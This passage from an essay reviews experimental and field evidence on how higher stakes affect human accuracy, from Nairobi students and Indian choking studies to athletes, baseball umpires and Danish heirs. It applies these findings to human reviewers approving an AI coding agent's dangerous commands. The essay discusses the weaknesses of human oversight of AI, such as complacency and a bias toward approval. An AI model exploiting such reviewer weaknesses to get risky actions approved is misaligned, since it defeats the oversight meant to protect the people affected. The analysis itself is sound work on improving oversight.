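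Before publishing, Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who knew the field to forecast the results. The forecasters saw how the unpaid students had done, and the most accurate set of predictions would earn $100. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25 percent with the smaller bonus and another 25 percent with the larger one. On the five tasks in the table, the share of correct answers rose by roughly 12 percent at each step. The forecasters correctly expected errors to remain even at the highest pay, but when a forecast missed by more than chance could explain, it was too optimistic nine times out of ten.

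People who design AI oversight make a similar forecast, usually without writing it down. If specialists who had seen the students' baseline scores still expected too much from higher stakes, a company that has never measured its reviewers' error rate probably expects too much as well.

### Why the extra time helped so little

Among students with the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. This is a correlation, and slower students may differ from faster ones in other ways, but it suggests that an extra 72 seconds would not have helped much even if every student had used them well. Enke and colleagues concluded that most of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort.

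That would explain why the Cognitive Reflection Test was the exception. A student who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the two prices and see the mistake at once. Rereading the mammography problem doesn't reveal a mistake this way, so a student who hasn't thought to compare the eight true positives with the 95 false ones can read it for ten minutes and feel surer of the wrong answer.

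Changing how the problem was presented reduced errors far more than raising the pay. With the smaller bonus, 81 percent of students got the card rule wrong when it was about numbers and colors, but only 41 percent did when it was about drinking age. Multiplying the bonus by 100 did not improve results on the numbers-and-colors version. Showing an overseer the message "this deletes the live customer records" may therefore prevent more errors than any bonus for reading the raw command carefully.

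The students' errors were also largely systematic. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, 39 percent of answers were correct, but about half were the tempting wrong answer. If the students had voted on the price of the ball, the wrong price would probably have won. The larger bonus made the tempting answer less common on this test, but it did not reduce the usual mistakes in the card tasks.

The students also didn't seem to realize how often they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 7, their average confidence was 6.2 on both the card tasks and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and it hardly changed with the bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students may have sensed that their extra effort wasn't helping, or may have been so sure of their answers from the start that they saw little need for more effort. The second explanation seems more likely because the ratings were so high. A reviewer who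 is that sure of a wrong answer has no reason to ask a colleague for help, even when the stakes are high.

### How far the Nairobi results reach

Enke and colleagues assigned the two bonuses at random, so the comparison between them is sound. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because every student answered the unpaid questions first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the difference.

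The students also answered only two paid questions, without feedback, training, reference books or anyone to consult. The experiment therefore shows how high stakes affect a person who is alone with an unfamiliar problem for a few minutes, but not what happens when a company responds to high stakes by training its reviewers for a year or requiring two of them to approve every deletion. The error rates at the larger bonus, from about 40 to 90 percent, look like the lowest that people in that position can reach.

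Enke and colleagues also chose their tasks because people were known to do badly on them. Much of an overseer's work is closer to the memory and detection tasks on which earlier studies found that pay improved performance. The Nairobi results don't show that stakes never matter, or that an experienced engineer is wrong about half of the commands she reads.

The money may also have hurt performance, because the thought of losing a month's income can be distracting. In an experiment in India by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the largest bonuses made people perform worse. If this happened to some of the students in Nairobi, it could have hidden part of the benefit of their extra effort.

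### When stakes change what people want

Some of the largest effects of stakes appear in experiments with no right answer. In the dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much to share with a stranger. According to Gneezy, reviews of these experiments find that people give away a slightly smaller share when the sum is larger. In a related game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither person gets anything. Players in northeast India rejected low offers much less often when large sums were at stake.

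Being fair now cost these people more money, so they acted less fairly, but they didn't become better or worse at deciding. Camerer and Hogarth similarly note that people in experiments often want to seem generous or daring, and that real money partly displaces those wishes. They consider this effect fundamentally different from thinking more clearly.

Less scatter in people's answers isn't always a sign of better decisions. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) had 1,195 people play the dictator game, some for real money and some for imaginary money. The researchers expected real money to make the answers less scattered, as it often does in other tasks. Instead, the answers were less scattered with imaginary money, because they clustered around an even split. Perhaps splitting evenly is the polite answer when it costs nothing, and real money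 revealed how much people differ.

Attitudes to risk also change with the stakes, and the clearest recent evidence again comes from Kenya. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Both choices can be described using one ball drawn from a bag of 100.

- In the first choice, the safe option pays 100 shillings whichever ball comes out. The gamble pays 500 shillings for ten of the balls, nothing for one, and 100 for the other 89.
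- In the second choice, the safer option pays 100 shillings for eleven of the balls. The gamble pays 500 for ten of them. The other 89 pay nothing in either case.

In each choice, 89 of the balls pay the same amount whichever option the person picks. The options differ only on the remaining 11, and in the same way in both choices. Expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, therefore predicts that someone who picks the safer option in one choice will also pick it in the other. Allais predicted that people would often take the certain money in the first choice and gamble in the second, especially if the sums were large.

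The experiment had 955 participants. Those playing for real money made only one of the two choices, so the measure of inconsistency is the gap between the percentages who chose the safer option in each. With the small prizes, 14.8 percent chose it in the first choice and 5.1 percent in the second, a gap of about 10 points. With prizes 100 times larger, when the top prize was worth four or five months' income, 56.0 percent chose it in the first and 31.8 percent in the second, a gap of about 24 points. People also took longer to decide with the larger prizes, 184 seconds on average compared with 155.

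Higher stakes moved people away from the standard theory, the opposite of what its defenders had predicted. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because random slips would push both percentages toward 50 and narrow the gap. But this doesn't mean people decided worse. Someone who turns down a small risk of losing several weeks' income may simply value certainty, and the choice has no objectively correct answer.

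Gneezy and colleagues also ran the experiment with imaginary money. With large imaginary prizes, the gap was about 31 points, which is closer to the 24 points for large real prizes than to the 10 points for small real ones. But the sample was too small to establish that large imaginary prizes were the closer match on this measure, and people played it safe less often with imaginary money than with large real sums. In an older experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, by contrast, multiplying real prizes by up to 90 made people much more cautious, but multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect. Researchers who study oversight can't let volunteers delete a real company's records, so they face the same choice between small real bonuses and imagined disasters. These experiments don't settle which is the better substitute.

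## When high stakes make performance worse

Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for a right answer, but this barely changed their accuracy. Seventeen years earlier, prizes of a similar size had made people in rural India do much worse. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) describes that experiment and two others as tests of choking, which means performing worse than usual because much depends on the result.

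### Six games in rural India

The 87 participants had an average of 5.6 years of schooling. Ariely and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three pay levels, with 28 to 30 people at each. Each person played six games. A "very good" score in a game earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the pay level. A "good" score earned half that, and anything lower earned nothing. The average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month, so someone at the top pay level who scored "very good" in every game would have earned nearly five months' spending.

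The table shows how many people reached at least a "good" score.

| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting nine metal pieces into a frame | 29% | 43% | 10% |
| Repeating a sequence of colored lights | 64% | 77% | 45% |
| Recalling the last three digits of a list | 64% | 73% | 59% |
| Steering a ball through a maze with holes | 64% | 50% | 28% |
| Throwing balls at a target | 25% | 40% | 38% |
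| Moving a ball along two rods | 25% | 23% | 17% |
| Average | 45% | 51% | 33% |

Raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made no clear difference, but raising it to 400 made performance worse. People scored "very good" in 26 percent of games at the lowest pay, 22 percent at the middle level and 6 percent at the highest. In the game with metal pieces, people had to fit all nine within two minutes to score "very good". A quarter of the lowest-paid group and a third of the middle group managed it, but nobody in the highest-paid group did.

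The overall drop is too large to be due to chance. The results for individual games are less certain because the groups were small. The best-paid people earned a significantly smaller share of the available money in only three of the six games, and high pay did not visibly worsen performance at throwing at a target.

The value of a in the break-even condition was slightly negative, because people failed to reach a "good" score more often at the highest pay (67 percent) than at the lowest (55 percent). If the harm from failing had grown a hundredfold, as the prize did, expected harm would have grown about 120-fold.

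### Adding numbers and solving anagrams

Ariely and colleagues then gave 24 undergraduates at MIT two tasks that differed in how much thinking they required. In one, the students alternately pressed two keys for four minutes. In the other, they had four minutes to work through up to 20 grids of 12 numbers, finding the two numbers in each grid that added up to 10. After an unpaid practice round, every student did each task once for up to $30 and once for up to $300. To earn anything, they had to reach 600 alternations in the first task or solve 10 grids in the second.

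The higher pay clearly improved the students' key-pressing, which takes only effort, but it made them worse at adding. The evidence for the decline in adding is weaker. The share of money they earned fell by a statistically significant amount, but the drop in the number who solved 10 grids narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The last experiment kept the pay the same and added an audience. At the University of Chicago, 39 students solved anagrams in sets of three, with one minute per set and 33 cents for each one they solved. Sometimes they worked privately, and sometimes one of them had to stand up and solve a set while the others watched. They solved an average of 1.16 anagrams per set in private and 0.67 in public. Each student performed in public only about twice, and the audience wasn't the only difference, since students stood beside the experimenter in public and sat at a desk in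 private. Still, of the three experiments, this one most resembles an overseer's situation, because she is more likely to face colleagues asking why she approved something than to receive a large bonus.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Carpenter and Benscheidt (2019), in *Advanced Counter-Biasing*, gave the adding task to 199 students, who could win $5 in one round and $50 in another by solving 10 grids. On average, the students solved more grids for the larger prize, 8.16 compared with 7.48 for the smaller one.

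Carpenter and Benscheidt nevertheless think they mostly replicated the MIT result, because 42 percent of the students solved fewer grids in the $50 round. This doesn't seem right. Scores vary by chance, so a little under half of the students would do worse in the $50 round even if the prize had no effect. By Carpenter and Benscheidt's count, 71 percent of the participants in the MIT experiment earned a smaller share of the available money when the stakes were high, which is harder to explain by chance.

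They also told half the students that any winnings from the $50 round would arrive two months later. About 35 percent of this group did worse in that round, compared with 49 percent of the students who expected to be paid immediately. A distant prize may be less distracting, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, used the adding task and anagrams. They published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards. Their 149 participants in Denmark earned either 2 or 10 kroner (about €0.26 or €1.30) per correct answer. The better-paid group solved about two more problems, on top of an average of about 22, but this could easily have been chance. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz also reanalyzed the MIT data and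 found a fairly large negative effect. An effect half that size would have been statistically significant in their sample.

Ten kroner is far less than a month's spending, however, so the Danish experiment doesn't contradict the one in India. The Nairobi experiment is a better comparison because its prizes were as large as those in India, and the average student there did no worse. Much of the evidence that enormous rewards harm thinking therefore comes from the 29 best-paid people in India and the 24 students at MIT.

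The results of earlier studies also conflict. In Gneezy's experiment with IQ questions, people did better with high pay per answer than with low pay. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz describe a German experiment with the same test and similar pay, in which people did worse with high pay.

Even experimenters who try to make people choke sometimes fail. In *Investigating Choking Under Pressure in Novice Participants Across Digital and Live Platforms*, Katsumata (2023) used money and a pretend recording of each person's performance to create pressure, a combination that had worked in earlier laboratory studies. People doing mental arithmetic online got no worse, and people putting golf balls in a laboratory improved. His measures of how much each person choked were mostly unreliable, so a company would probably struggle to screen out reviewers who can't handle pressure.

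### Three explanations for choking

The oldest explanation is that people can be too worked up to do well. In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave animals electric shocks for entering the wrong part of a cage, and the animals learned to avoid it fastest when the shocks were of medium strength. Later psychologists generalized this into the Yerkes-Dodson law, under which performance improves with arousal, meaning bodily and mental alertness, up to a point and then declines. That point depends on how difficult the task is.

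This is weak support for a law about human decisions. The animals were learning to avoid pain, whereas an overseer uses knowledge she already has. The results from India don't fit the law very well either, because people did about equally well at the two lower pay levels instead of doing better at the higher of the two. Ariely and colleagues had also expected high pay to hurt performance in tasks that required movement or creativity, but not in the two games of concentration, which involved repeating sequences of lights and recalling digits. When scores in those games fell as well, they suggested that the prizes might have pushed people past the best level for concentration too. They may be right, but if researchers can decide where the best level is after seeing the results, almost any result will fit the law.

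The law suggests that extreme pressure would impair people's judgment on hard decisions before it affected easy ones. Strong motivation may also narrow people's attention. This could help the reviewer check a line that someone has already flagged, but make her more likely to miss an unexpected problem elsewhere.

Another explanation is worry. Thoughts about the prize, or about failing, take up space in working memory, which can hold only the few things a person is working on at once. A distracted person doing the adding task might notice that 0.34 and 0.66 make a whole number and choose 6.34 and 4.66, without realizing that they add up to 11. If this explanation is right, pressure should do the most damage to reasoning with several steps, such as working out what a script will delete after it has changed folders twice. It should do less damage to judgments people can make at a glance.

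The third explanation applies mainly to practised movements. Beginners at golf think about each part of the swing, but experienced players do it automatically. Under pressure, they may start to control each part consciously again and lose their fluency. Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues (2020), in *Performance under pressure in skill tasks*, describe a golf experiment that supports this. Among people putting under pressure, those who also had to count down from 100 did better than those who concentrated only on the putt. If worry had been using up their working memory, counting should have made them putt worse. Reading a report is not a practised movement, so this explanation predicts little harm to the reader's judgment.

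Worry seems to matter more than bodily arousal when people fear being judged. Katsumata describes a study of experienced field hockey players in which some performed in front of peers and a camera, believing their coaches would review the recording. These players got worse, while players offered money got better. Negative thoughts about the situation predicted the decline, but awareness of bodily tension did not. Surprisingly, players who had both the audience and the offer of money didn't choke.

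### Athletes at decisive moments

Sports provide far more data than laboratories, and the athletes care about the result. Cao, Price and Stone analyzed eight seasons of free throws, which players take from the same spot with nobody defending, in *Performance Under Pressure in the NBA* (2011). In the final seconds of very close games, players' success rate was 5 to 10 percentage points below normal. Weaker shooters were more likely to choke, as were players who had just missed the first shot of a pair. The stakes mattered much more than crowd size. The expected success rate fell by 8.8 percent when a player's team was one point behind with less than 15 seconds left, but by only about 1 percent for every 10,000 extra spectators.

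Fear of losing may explain part of this. Ötting and colleagues cite another analysis of NBA free throws, in which players did much worse when their team was one or two points behind or one point ahead. They did better when the score was tied, when a miss leads to overtime rather than defeat.

In *Incentives, Performance and Choking in Darts*, Klein Teeselink, Potter van Loon and colleagues (2018) compared professional, amateur and youth players across 29,381 matches. They looked at turns in which one accurate dart would win the round. When that dart would also win the match, and the opponent was threatening to do the same on the next turn, players in the two amateur leagues were 5 and 8 percentage points less likely to succeed than when neither was true. Youth players were 9 points less likely to succeed, a large drop given that they normally succeeded only 36 percent of the time. Professionals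 were 2.5 points less likely to succeed, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ötting and colleagues examined 32,274 dart throws by professionals and found neither choking nor improvement under pressure. *An analysis of the impact of pressure on performance among professional darts* (2023) reports the same for more than sixty tournaments. Training may have taught these players to cope with pressure, or players who can't cope may never become professionals, but Klein Teeselink and colleagues couldn't tell which.

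Even elite athletes don't always perform well under pressure, as the free throws show. In *Choking under pressure in Elite Recurve Archery*, Zhao (2024) found that top archers shot substantially worse with the last arrow of a set than with the first two. Evidence on soccer penalties is mixed. In studies that Ötting and colleagues review, professionals scored less often as penalties became more important, but they scored more often under pressure in German cup shootouts.

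These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments, because nobody assigns the pressure at random and other things also change near the end of a match. But the pattern in darts is hard to explain by tiredness alone, since Klein Teeselink and colleagues compared each player's own throws within the same match and adjusted for the number of throws so far.

### Mental work under pressure

Pressure can also improve thinking. In *Performing Up to Par?*, Mesghina, Au Yeung and Richland found that pressure raised undergraduates' effort and scores on a cognitive task.

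*Performance Under Pressure*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, pools many experiments in a meta-analysis to find out when pressure helps and when it hurts. The effects varied widely, and none of the experimental features it examined predicted their direction. The dissertation also re-examines published claims that the effect of pressure depends on particular circumstances, and finds the evidence for them poor. These results should lower confidence in all three explanations of choking. Each may describe something real, but even together they can't yet predict whether pressure will help or hurt performance on a given task.

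Penalties for mistakes can affect performance differently from rewards for correct answers. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* describes an experiment in which volunteers answered as many questions as they could in short intervals. They worked faster without becoming less accurate when right answers earned more, but more slowly and accurately when wrong answers carried larger penalties.

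An overseer who fears blame is in much the same position as the volunteers facing larger penalties, so fear could make her more accurate as long as she is free to slow down.

### What carries over to a reviewer

Reviewing the AI coding agent's changes doesn't rely on a practised physical movement, so we can't infer much from free throws and darts about how well the reviewer will judge a dangerous command. The experiments on mental tasks are closer to her work, and their results are mixed. If pressure does hurt her performance, it will probably do so by making her worry. She may lose track of which folder the command is working in while she imagines explaining a lost database to her manager.

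Deadlines probably make this worse. The MIT students had four minutes for their grids, and the Chicago students had one minute for each set of anagrams. The volunteers facing larger penalties protected their accuracy by taking longer, but neither group of students could do that. The reviewer can usually take longer too, unless an engineer is waiting for her approval to fix a website that is down. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied the stakes and the deadline separately, but it suggests that urgent approvals deserve more concern than those that are only important.

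She may also have less practice working under pressure than her experience suggests. Professional darts players often face decisive throws, and these are nearly the same as the throws they practise every day. Dangerous commands are rare in her work, so she may be an expert at reviewing code but have little experience of doing it when a great deal depends on her.

Even so, choking is probably not the main reason to worry about high-stakes approvals. Suppose the reviewer normally gets 8 percent of dangerous commands wrong, and pressure affects her as badly as it affected the best-paid people in India. If her failures rose by about a quarter, as theirs did, her error rate would be 10 percent. If her successes fell by more than a quarter, as theirs also did, it would be about 33 percent. Choking would then multiply the expected harm by between 1.2 and 4, which is small compared with the 10,000-fold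 difference in cost between a lost database and a bad spelling fix.

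## Field studies of professionals, investors and game-show contestants

The people in India and at MIT who did worse when offered large prizes were new to the tasks and would probably never be offered such prizes again. Professionals make important decisions every working day, with training, feedback and a reputation to protect, so they are a better guide to how a company's reviewers might behave. It is hard to find a profession in which researchers can check whether each decision was right. Baseball umpires are the best example, because cameras in every major-league ballpark have recorded the path of the ball since 2008.

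### How umpires respond to important pitches

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball toward a batter, who may swing at it or let it go by. If he doesn't swing, an umpire behind the plate decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box from roughly the batter's knees to his chest. If it did, the umpire calls a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. Otherwise he calls a "ball", and four of those let the batter walk to first base.

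Archsmith and colleagues compared umpires' calls with camera records for about 3 million pitches between 2008 and 2018. Umpires at this level have usually worked seven to ten years in lower leagues, and an experienced one earns about $350,000 a season. Each makes around 120 of these calls in a three-hour game and gets 84 percent of them right.

The study measures stakes unusually well. Archsmith and colleagues simulated 5 million games to estimate a team's chance of winning from any situation, then calculated how much that chance would change if the umpire called a strike instead of a ball. The average change was 1.4 percentage points, but for one pitch in a hundred it was 8 points or more, typically near the end of a close game. Because the stakes change from pitch to pitch while the umpire, the teams and the stadium stay the same, the study can measure how much the umpire's accuracy changes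 as the stakes rise.

Umpires were more accurate when more depended on the call. In the 2021 working paper, accuracy rose by about 0.61 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in a call's importance, equal to 1.6 percentage points of winning chance. Umpires get 16 percent of calls wrong, so this removes about one error in 26. The version that Archsmith and colleagues published in *The Economic Journal* in 2025 reaches the same conclusions. They point out that an improvement of this size would lift the median umpire to the 73rd percentile, but that is mostly because umpires differ so little from each other.

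The improvement is far too small to meet the break-even condition. A pitch of median importance changes a team's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point, and one at the 99th percentile changes it by 8. If the trend holds that far, the error rate would fall from about 16.2 to 13.5 percent while the stakes rise eightfold, so the expected harm from a call would grow almost sevenfold. The value of *a* would be about 0.09, the same as in Dean and Neligh's experiment with red and blue balls.

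An umpire's salary doesn't depend on which team wins, so he needs some other reason to care. In Maryland Today's *MLB Umpires Save Energy for the Hard Calls*, Archsmith suggests that umpires want to avoid public attention. A mistake on a routine call draws little criticism, but one with the bases full ends up in the news. Scrutiny from fans and journalists therefore gives umpires some incentive to be more careful on calls that matter more to the teams. The reviewer of the AI coding agent's changes has no such audience, so her employer would have to create that incentive in some other way.

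### Attention as a limited budget

Umpires seem to trade accuracy on other pitches for extra accuracy on important ones. Their accuracy on a pitch fell by 0.32 points for each standard deviation of importance that had built up earlier in the half-inning (the period in which one team bats). It also fell by 0.49 points for each standard deviation in the expected importance of the pitches still to come. Archsmith and colleagues conclude that umpires have limited attention, that important calls use it up, and that umpires save some of it when they expect important calls later.

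The differences between umpires support this reading. Those who improved most on important pitches also tended to lose the most accuracy when important pitches came before or after the one they were judging.

The budget seems to refill quickly. The umpire gets about two minutes off when the teams swap places after each half-inning, and important calls before the break had no detectable effect on his accuracy after it.

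The working paper's averages imply that if every pitch in a half-inning became twice as important, the umpire would be slightly less accurate overall. On an average pitch, he would gain about 0.5 points of accuracy from that pitch's greater importance, but lose about 0.2 points because earlier pitches had mattered more and about 0.6 points because later ones would. This extrapolates well beyond ordinary games, but it suggests that umpires mostly shift attention from minor pitches to major ones and add little attention overall.

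A reviewer who sees mostly spelling fixes can also take attention from them and give it to the dangerous changes. If her employer sends her only dangerous changes, she has no easy ones to take attention from. AWS's advice to ask for human review only for risky operations may therefore help less than it seems to, although it gives the reviewer fewer decisions and more time to rest between them.

Umpires responded least to importance in the ninth inning, normally the last. The effect there was less than a third as large as in the third and fourth innings. Archsmith and colleagues think umpires may be too tired by then to regain their focus. The ninth inning also has the most extreme stakes, and extra care may stop helping beyond a certain point. If so, umpires get more than 13.5 percent of the most important pitches wrong, and the value of a is lower than 0.09.

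### Reluctance to make the decisive call

High stakes might also change which call an umpire favors when he isn't sure. An umpire can become less willing to call strikes without getting any better at telling strikes from balls, according to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026).

Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike*, looked for bias in more than a million calls by baseball umpires. They focused on pitches at the edge of the strike zone, which umpires ordinarily call strikes half the time. When the batter had two strikes, so that one more would put him out, umpires called 31 percent of these pitches strikes. When he had three balls, so that one more would let him walk, they called 58 percent strikes. In both situations, umpires favored the call that kept the batter at the plate.

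The average umpire had to be 64 percent sure of a third strike to call it half the time, and even the least biased umpire had to be 55 percent sure. Mooney (2014), in *Research*, quotes Green as saying the most biased umpires go from calling some pitches strikes half the time to almost never doing so. Overall, this bias changed about 1 percent of calls.

Umpires were also more reluctant to call a third strike when they had to decide immediately. This happens on about 2 percent of pitches, when the catcher needs to know whether to throw the ball to another base. Green and Daniels therefore think the reluctance comes from a snap reaction rather than careful thought.

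Guy Molyneux, a political pollster who also analyzes baseball, argued more charitably in Baseball Prospectus that umpires lean because it makes them right more often. When a batter has two strikes and no balls, pitchers usually throw outside the zone and hope he will swing anyway. The batter swings at anything close, so only 9 percent of the pitches left for the umpire to judge are true strikes. If the umpire can't quite tell where one went, his best guess is that it was outside.

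Molyneux's figures for 2010 to 2015 show how much the situation matters.

| Situation | Pitches that were true strikes | True strikes judged correctly | True balls judged correctly | All calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balls, no strikes | 44% | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| No balls, two strikes | 9% | 63% | 97% | 94% |
| Three balls, no strikes | 58% | 93% | 77% | 87% |
| Three balls, two strikes | 20% | 72% | 93% | 89% |

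Overall accuracy can therefore rise while umpires become less willing to make the decisive call. On the first pitch to a batter, they are wrong 14 percent of the time and miss 13 percent of true strikes. With two strikes and no balls, they are wrong only 6 percent of the time but miss 37 percent of true strikes. Those misses barely affect the overall error rate because true strikes are rare in that count. If umpires judged these pitches the way they judge the first one, they would catch more strikes but get about 15 percent of these calls wrong.

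Molyneux has good evidence that umpires aren't simply avoiding the decisive call. Their strike zone already shrinks when the batter has one strike, although no call can put him out yet. With three balls and two strikes, either call ends the batter's turn, so an umpire who only wanted to prolong it would have no reason to favor either one. Umpires still favor calling a ball, which is the better guess because only one in five of these pitches is a true strike. Green himself later gave a similar explanation, telling Knowledge at Wharton that umpires may be accepting some bias in exchange for accuracy, by using what they know about pitchers and batters to make up for what they can't see.

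Fear of criticism may still play some part. Vedantam reports in *Fear Of Blowing Big Calls May Affect How Umpires Do Their Jobs* that the lean was stronger in games with larger television audiences. The size of the audience doesn't help an umpire judge where the ball went, so unless pitchers also throw differently in big games, the most likely reason is that umpires don't want millions of people to see them get a decisive call wrong. Vedantam also reports that the league tends to choose consistent umpires for big games, even if others are more accurate.

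Molyneux's figures also raise a problem for Archsmith and colleagues. Pitches that could end a batter's turn tend to be more important, and some of them are much easier to judge than others. The working paper's main estimates don't adjust for the number of balls and strikes or for where the pitch crossed the plate. Adjusting for other features of the pitch, such as speed and spin, made little difference. But accuracy varies by 8 points across the situations in the table, compared with an effect of 0.61 points. Some of the umpires' apparent improvement may come from easier pitches, although harder pitches could also have made the improvement look smaller than it was.

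A bias that works well for umpires could be disastrous for a reviewer overseeing AI. Wrongly calling a strike does about as much harm to a team as wrongly calling a ball, so an umpire does well to make as few mistakes as possible. For the reviewer, approving a dangerous change is much worse than rejecting a safe one, so a bias toward approval could let dangerous changes through while her overall accuracy looks excellent.

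If she is also reluctant to make decisive calls, the effect will probably depend on what happens when she does nothing. If the agent keeps working until she stops it, she may hesitate too long before stopping it. If the agent needs her approval before it deletes anything, the same reluctance could protect the database.

### Biases that weaken under scrutiny

Some systematic errors by umpires shrink when more depends on being right. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2007) found that umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but only when they faced little scrutiny. The bias appeared at poorly attended games and in ballparks without computerized monitoring, and only on pitches that couldn't end the batter's turn.

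The University of Akron's *Not just in baseball* describes a study of make-up calls, in which an umpire who has wronged one team favors it soon afterwards. The researchers expected these calls to be more common at pivotal moments, when the umpire would feel worse about his mistake, but found they were less common.

In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) had loan officers in India judge old loan applications. Some officers earned a flat fee, while others earned more if they approved loans that borrowers had repaid. Officers on the flat fee were about 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. This was an error, because the order of the applications was unrelated to their quality. The researchers think it arises because people underestimate how often streaks happen by chance. Stronger incentives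 made the error much smaller. Banks had dealt with the applications long before, so nothing was at stake for the borrowers, and the experiment measures only the effect of the officers' own incentives.

These results are more encouraging than those from Nairobi. One reason may be that umpires and loan officers already know how to judge a pitch or an application. They only have to keep something irrelevant from influencing them, which people can do by paying more attention.

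Higher stakes may likewise help a reviewer who is going easy on an agent because its last 50 changes were fine.

### Investors who suddenly have more to lose

Umpires have about a second to decide, but investors can take years to correct a mistake, and the money they lose is their own. If high stakes improve anyone's decisions, they should improve investors' decisions.

Wealthier Danish investors, who tend to have more money at stake, are less likely to own only Danish shares, but the higher stakes may not be the reason. Andersen and colleagues found that 88 percent of the poorest twentieth of Danish investors owned only Danish shares, compared with 17 percent of the wealthiest twentieth. Danish shares make up less than 1 percent of the world's stock market, so investors who own no others take a risk they could easily spread. But the wealthiest were also almost four times as likely to have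 training in finance, and some may have become wealthy because they invested well.

A parent's sudden death comes closer to an experiment, because it raises the stakes at a moment the heir didn't choose. Andersen and colleagues used official records of causes of death to find parents who had died without warning, often within hours of a change in their health. They kept only deaths that left no surviving spouse, so that the money went to the children. Many heirs would have known roughly how much they stood to inherit, but they didn't expect to have to manage it so suddenly.

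The December 2022 draft covers about 66,500 heirs. Among the quarter who inherited the most, the median heir received three times their annual earnings and more than four times their existing financial wealth. The heirs had no tax reason to keep or sell their parents' investments.

Andersen and colleagues tracked five mistakes. Three are failures to spread risk: owning only Danish shares, owning no mutual funds, and concentrating money in a few shares. The fourth is paying high fees for an index fund when a cheaper one exists. The fifth is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. A million kroner is about €134,000.

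| Measure | Average change after inheriting | Change per million kroner inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Owns only Danish shares | Down 3.3 points | Down 0.7 points |
| Owns a mutual fund | Up 3.3 points | Up 0.7 points |
| Concentration (1 = all in one share) | Down 0.03 | Down 0.007 |
| Index fund fees | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disposition effect | No clear change | No clear change |

Both columns measure slopes, but they aren't very consistent with each other. The average heir received 481,000 kroner. At 0.7 points per million, that should have reduced the proportion owning only Danish shares by about 0.3 points, but it fell by 3.3 points. Perhaps the first few thousand kroner matter much more than the rest, or perhaps most of the change came from dealing with a parent's estate, regardless of the amount inherited.

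Andersen and colleagues divide the share of heirs who owned only Danish shares by the effect per million, and estimate that it would take an inheritance of 87.6 million kroner (€11.8 million) to eliminate this mistake. Only 1 percent of Danes have more than about 6 million kroner in financial wealth. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 55 million to 200 million kroner, and even that range assumes that the trend continues in a straight line far beyond almost any real inheritance. But the general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. For an heir whose savings grew fivefold, a is below 0.05 using either column of the table.

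Wealthy parents might also pass on financial skill, which would make large inheritances look more helpful than they are. Andersen and colleagues therefore compared heirs whose parents left similar amounts but who split the money with different numbers of siblings. They also looked at families in which one adult sibling, unmarried and without children, had died before the parent, so the others inherited more. In both comparisons, people who inherited more made fewer mistakes, though the improvement was again small in the families that had lost a child.

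Most of the improvement came from the inherited investments themselves and required no decision by the heir. Someone who owns only Danish shares and inherits a parent's foreign shares then owns both, even if he never opens the account. The effect of what heirs themselves bought and sold was smaller still.

Training in finance helped slightly. For each million kroner inherited, the likelihood of owning only Danish shares fell by 0.2 percentage points more among heirs with a degree or apprenticeship in finance than among other heirs. Years of experience in the stock market made no difference. An investor can own only Danish shares for 20 years without learning that he should have diversified, just as a reviewer can approve changes for years without learning which ones nearly caused disasters.

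The most likely explanation for these results is that many heirs didn't know they were making a mistake, so having more money gave them no reason to look for one. Weak incentives can't explain the results, because the heirs bore their own losses. Lack of time can't either, because Andersen and colleagues followed them for up to five years.

Two other studies of investors also find that larger stakes help little. In *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation*, Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues studied Swedish lottery players, whose prizes are more clearly a matter of luck than inheritances are. Among people who had owned no shares, winning $150,000 raised the proportion who owned some by 12 percentage points. Standard economic models predict a far larger rise. If staying out of the stock market is a mistake, as those models imply, most of these people kept making it after they became much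 richer.

Pengfei Sui and Baolian Wang followed people who invested real money in one account and imaginary money in another. According to the University of Florida, where Wang teaches, the same people showed stronger biases with the real money. This is the opposite of what we would expect if higher stakes improved decisions, although people may use a practice account differently, for example to try strategies they would never risk their savings on.

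### Expensive mistakes at work and on television

Many of the best-known examples of costly mistakes measure only a level.

Andersen and colleagues cite a study of retirement savings, *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2011). Many American employers add money to workers' retirement accounts in proportion to what the workers pay in, up to a limit. Workers older than 59½ can withdraw their savings without a penalty. If they pay in too little to get their employer's full contribution, they are turning down free money, and no taste for risk or for spending now can justify it. At the average company in the study, 36 percent of eligible older workers did this, and it cost them about 1.6 percent of their annual pay. When the researchers explained the free money to some of them in a survey, their contributions hardly rose.

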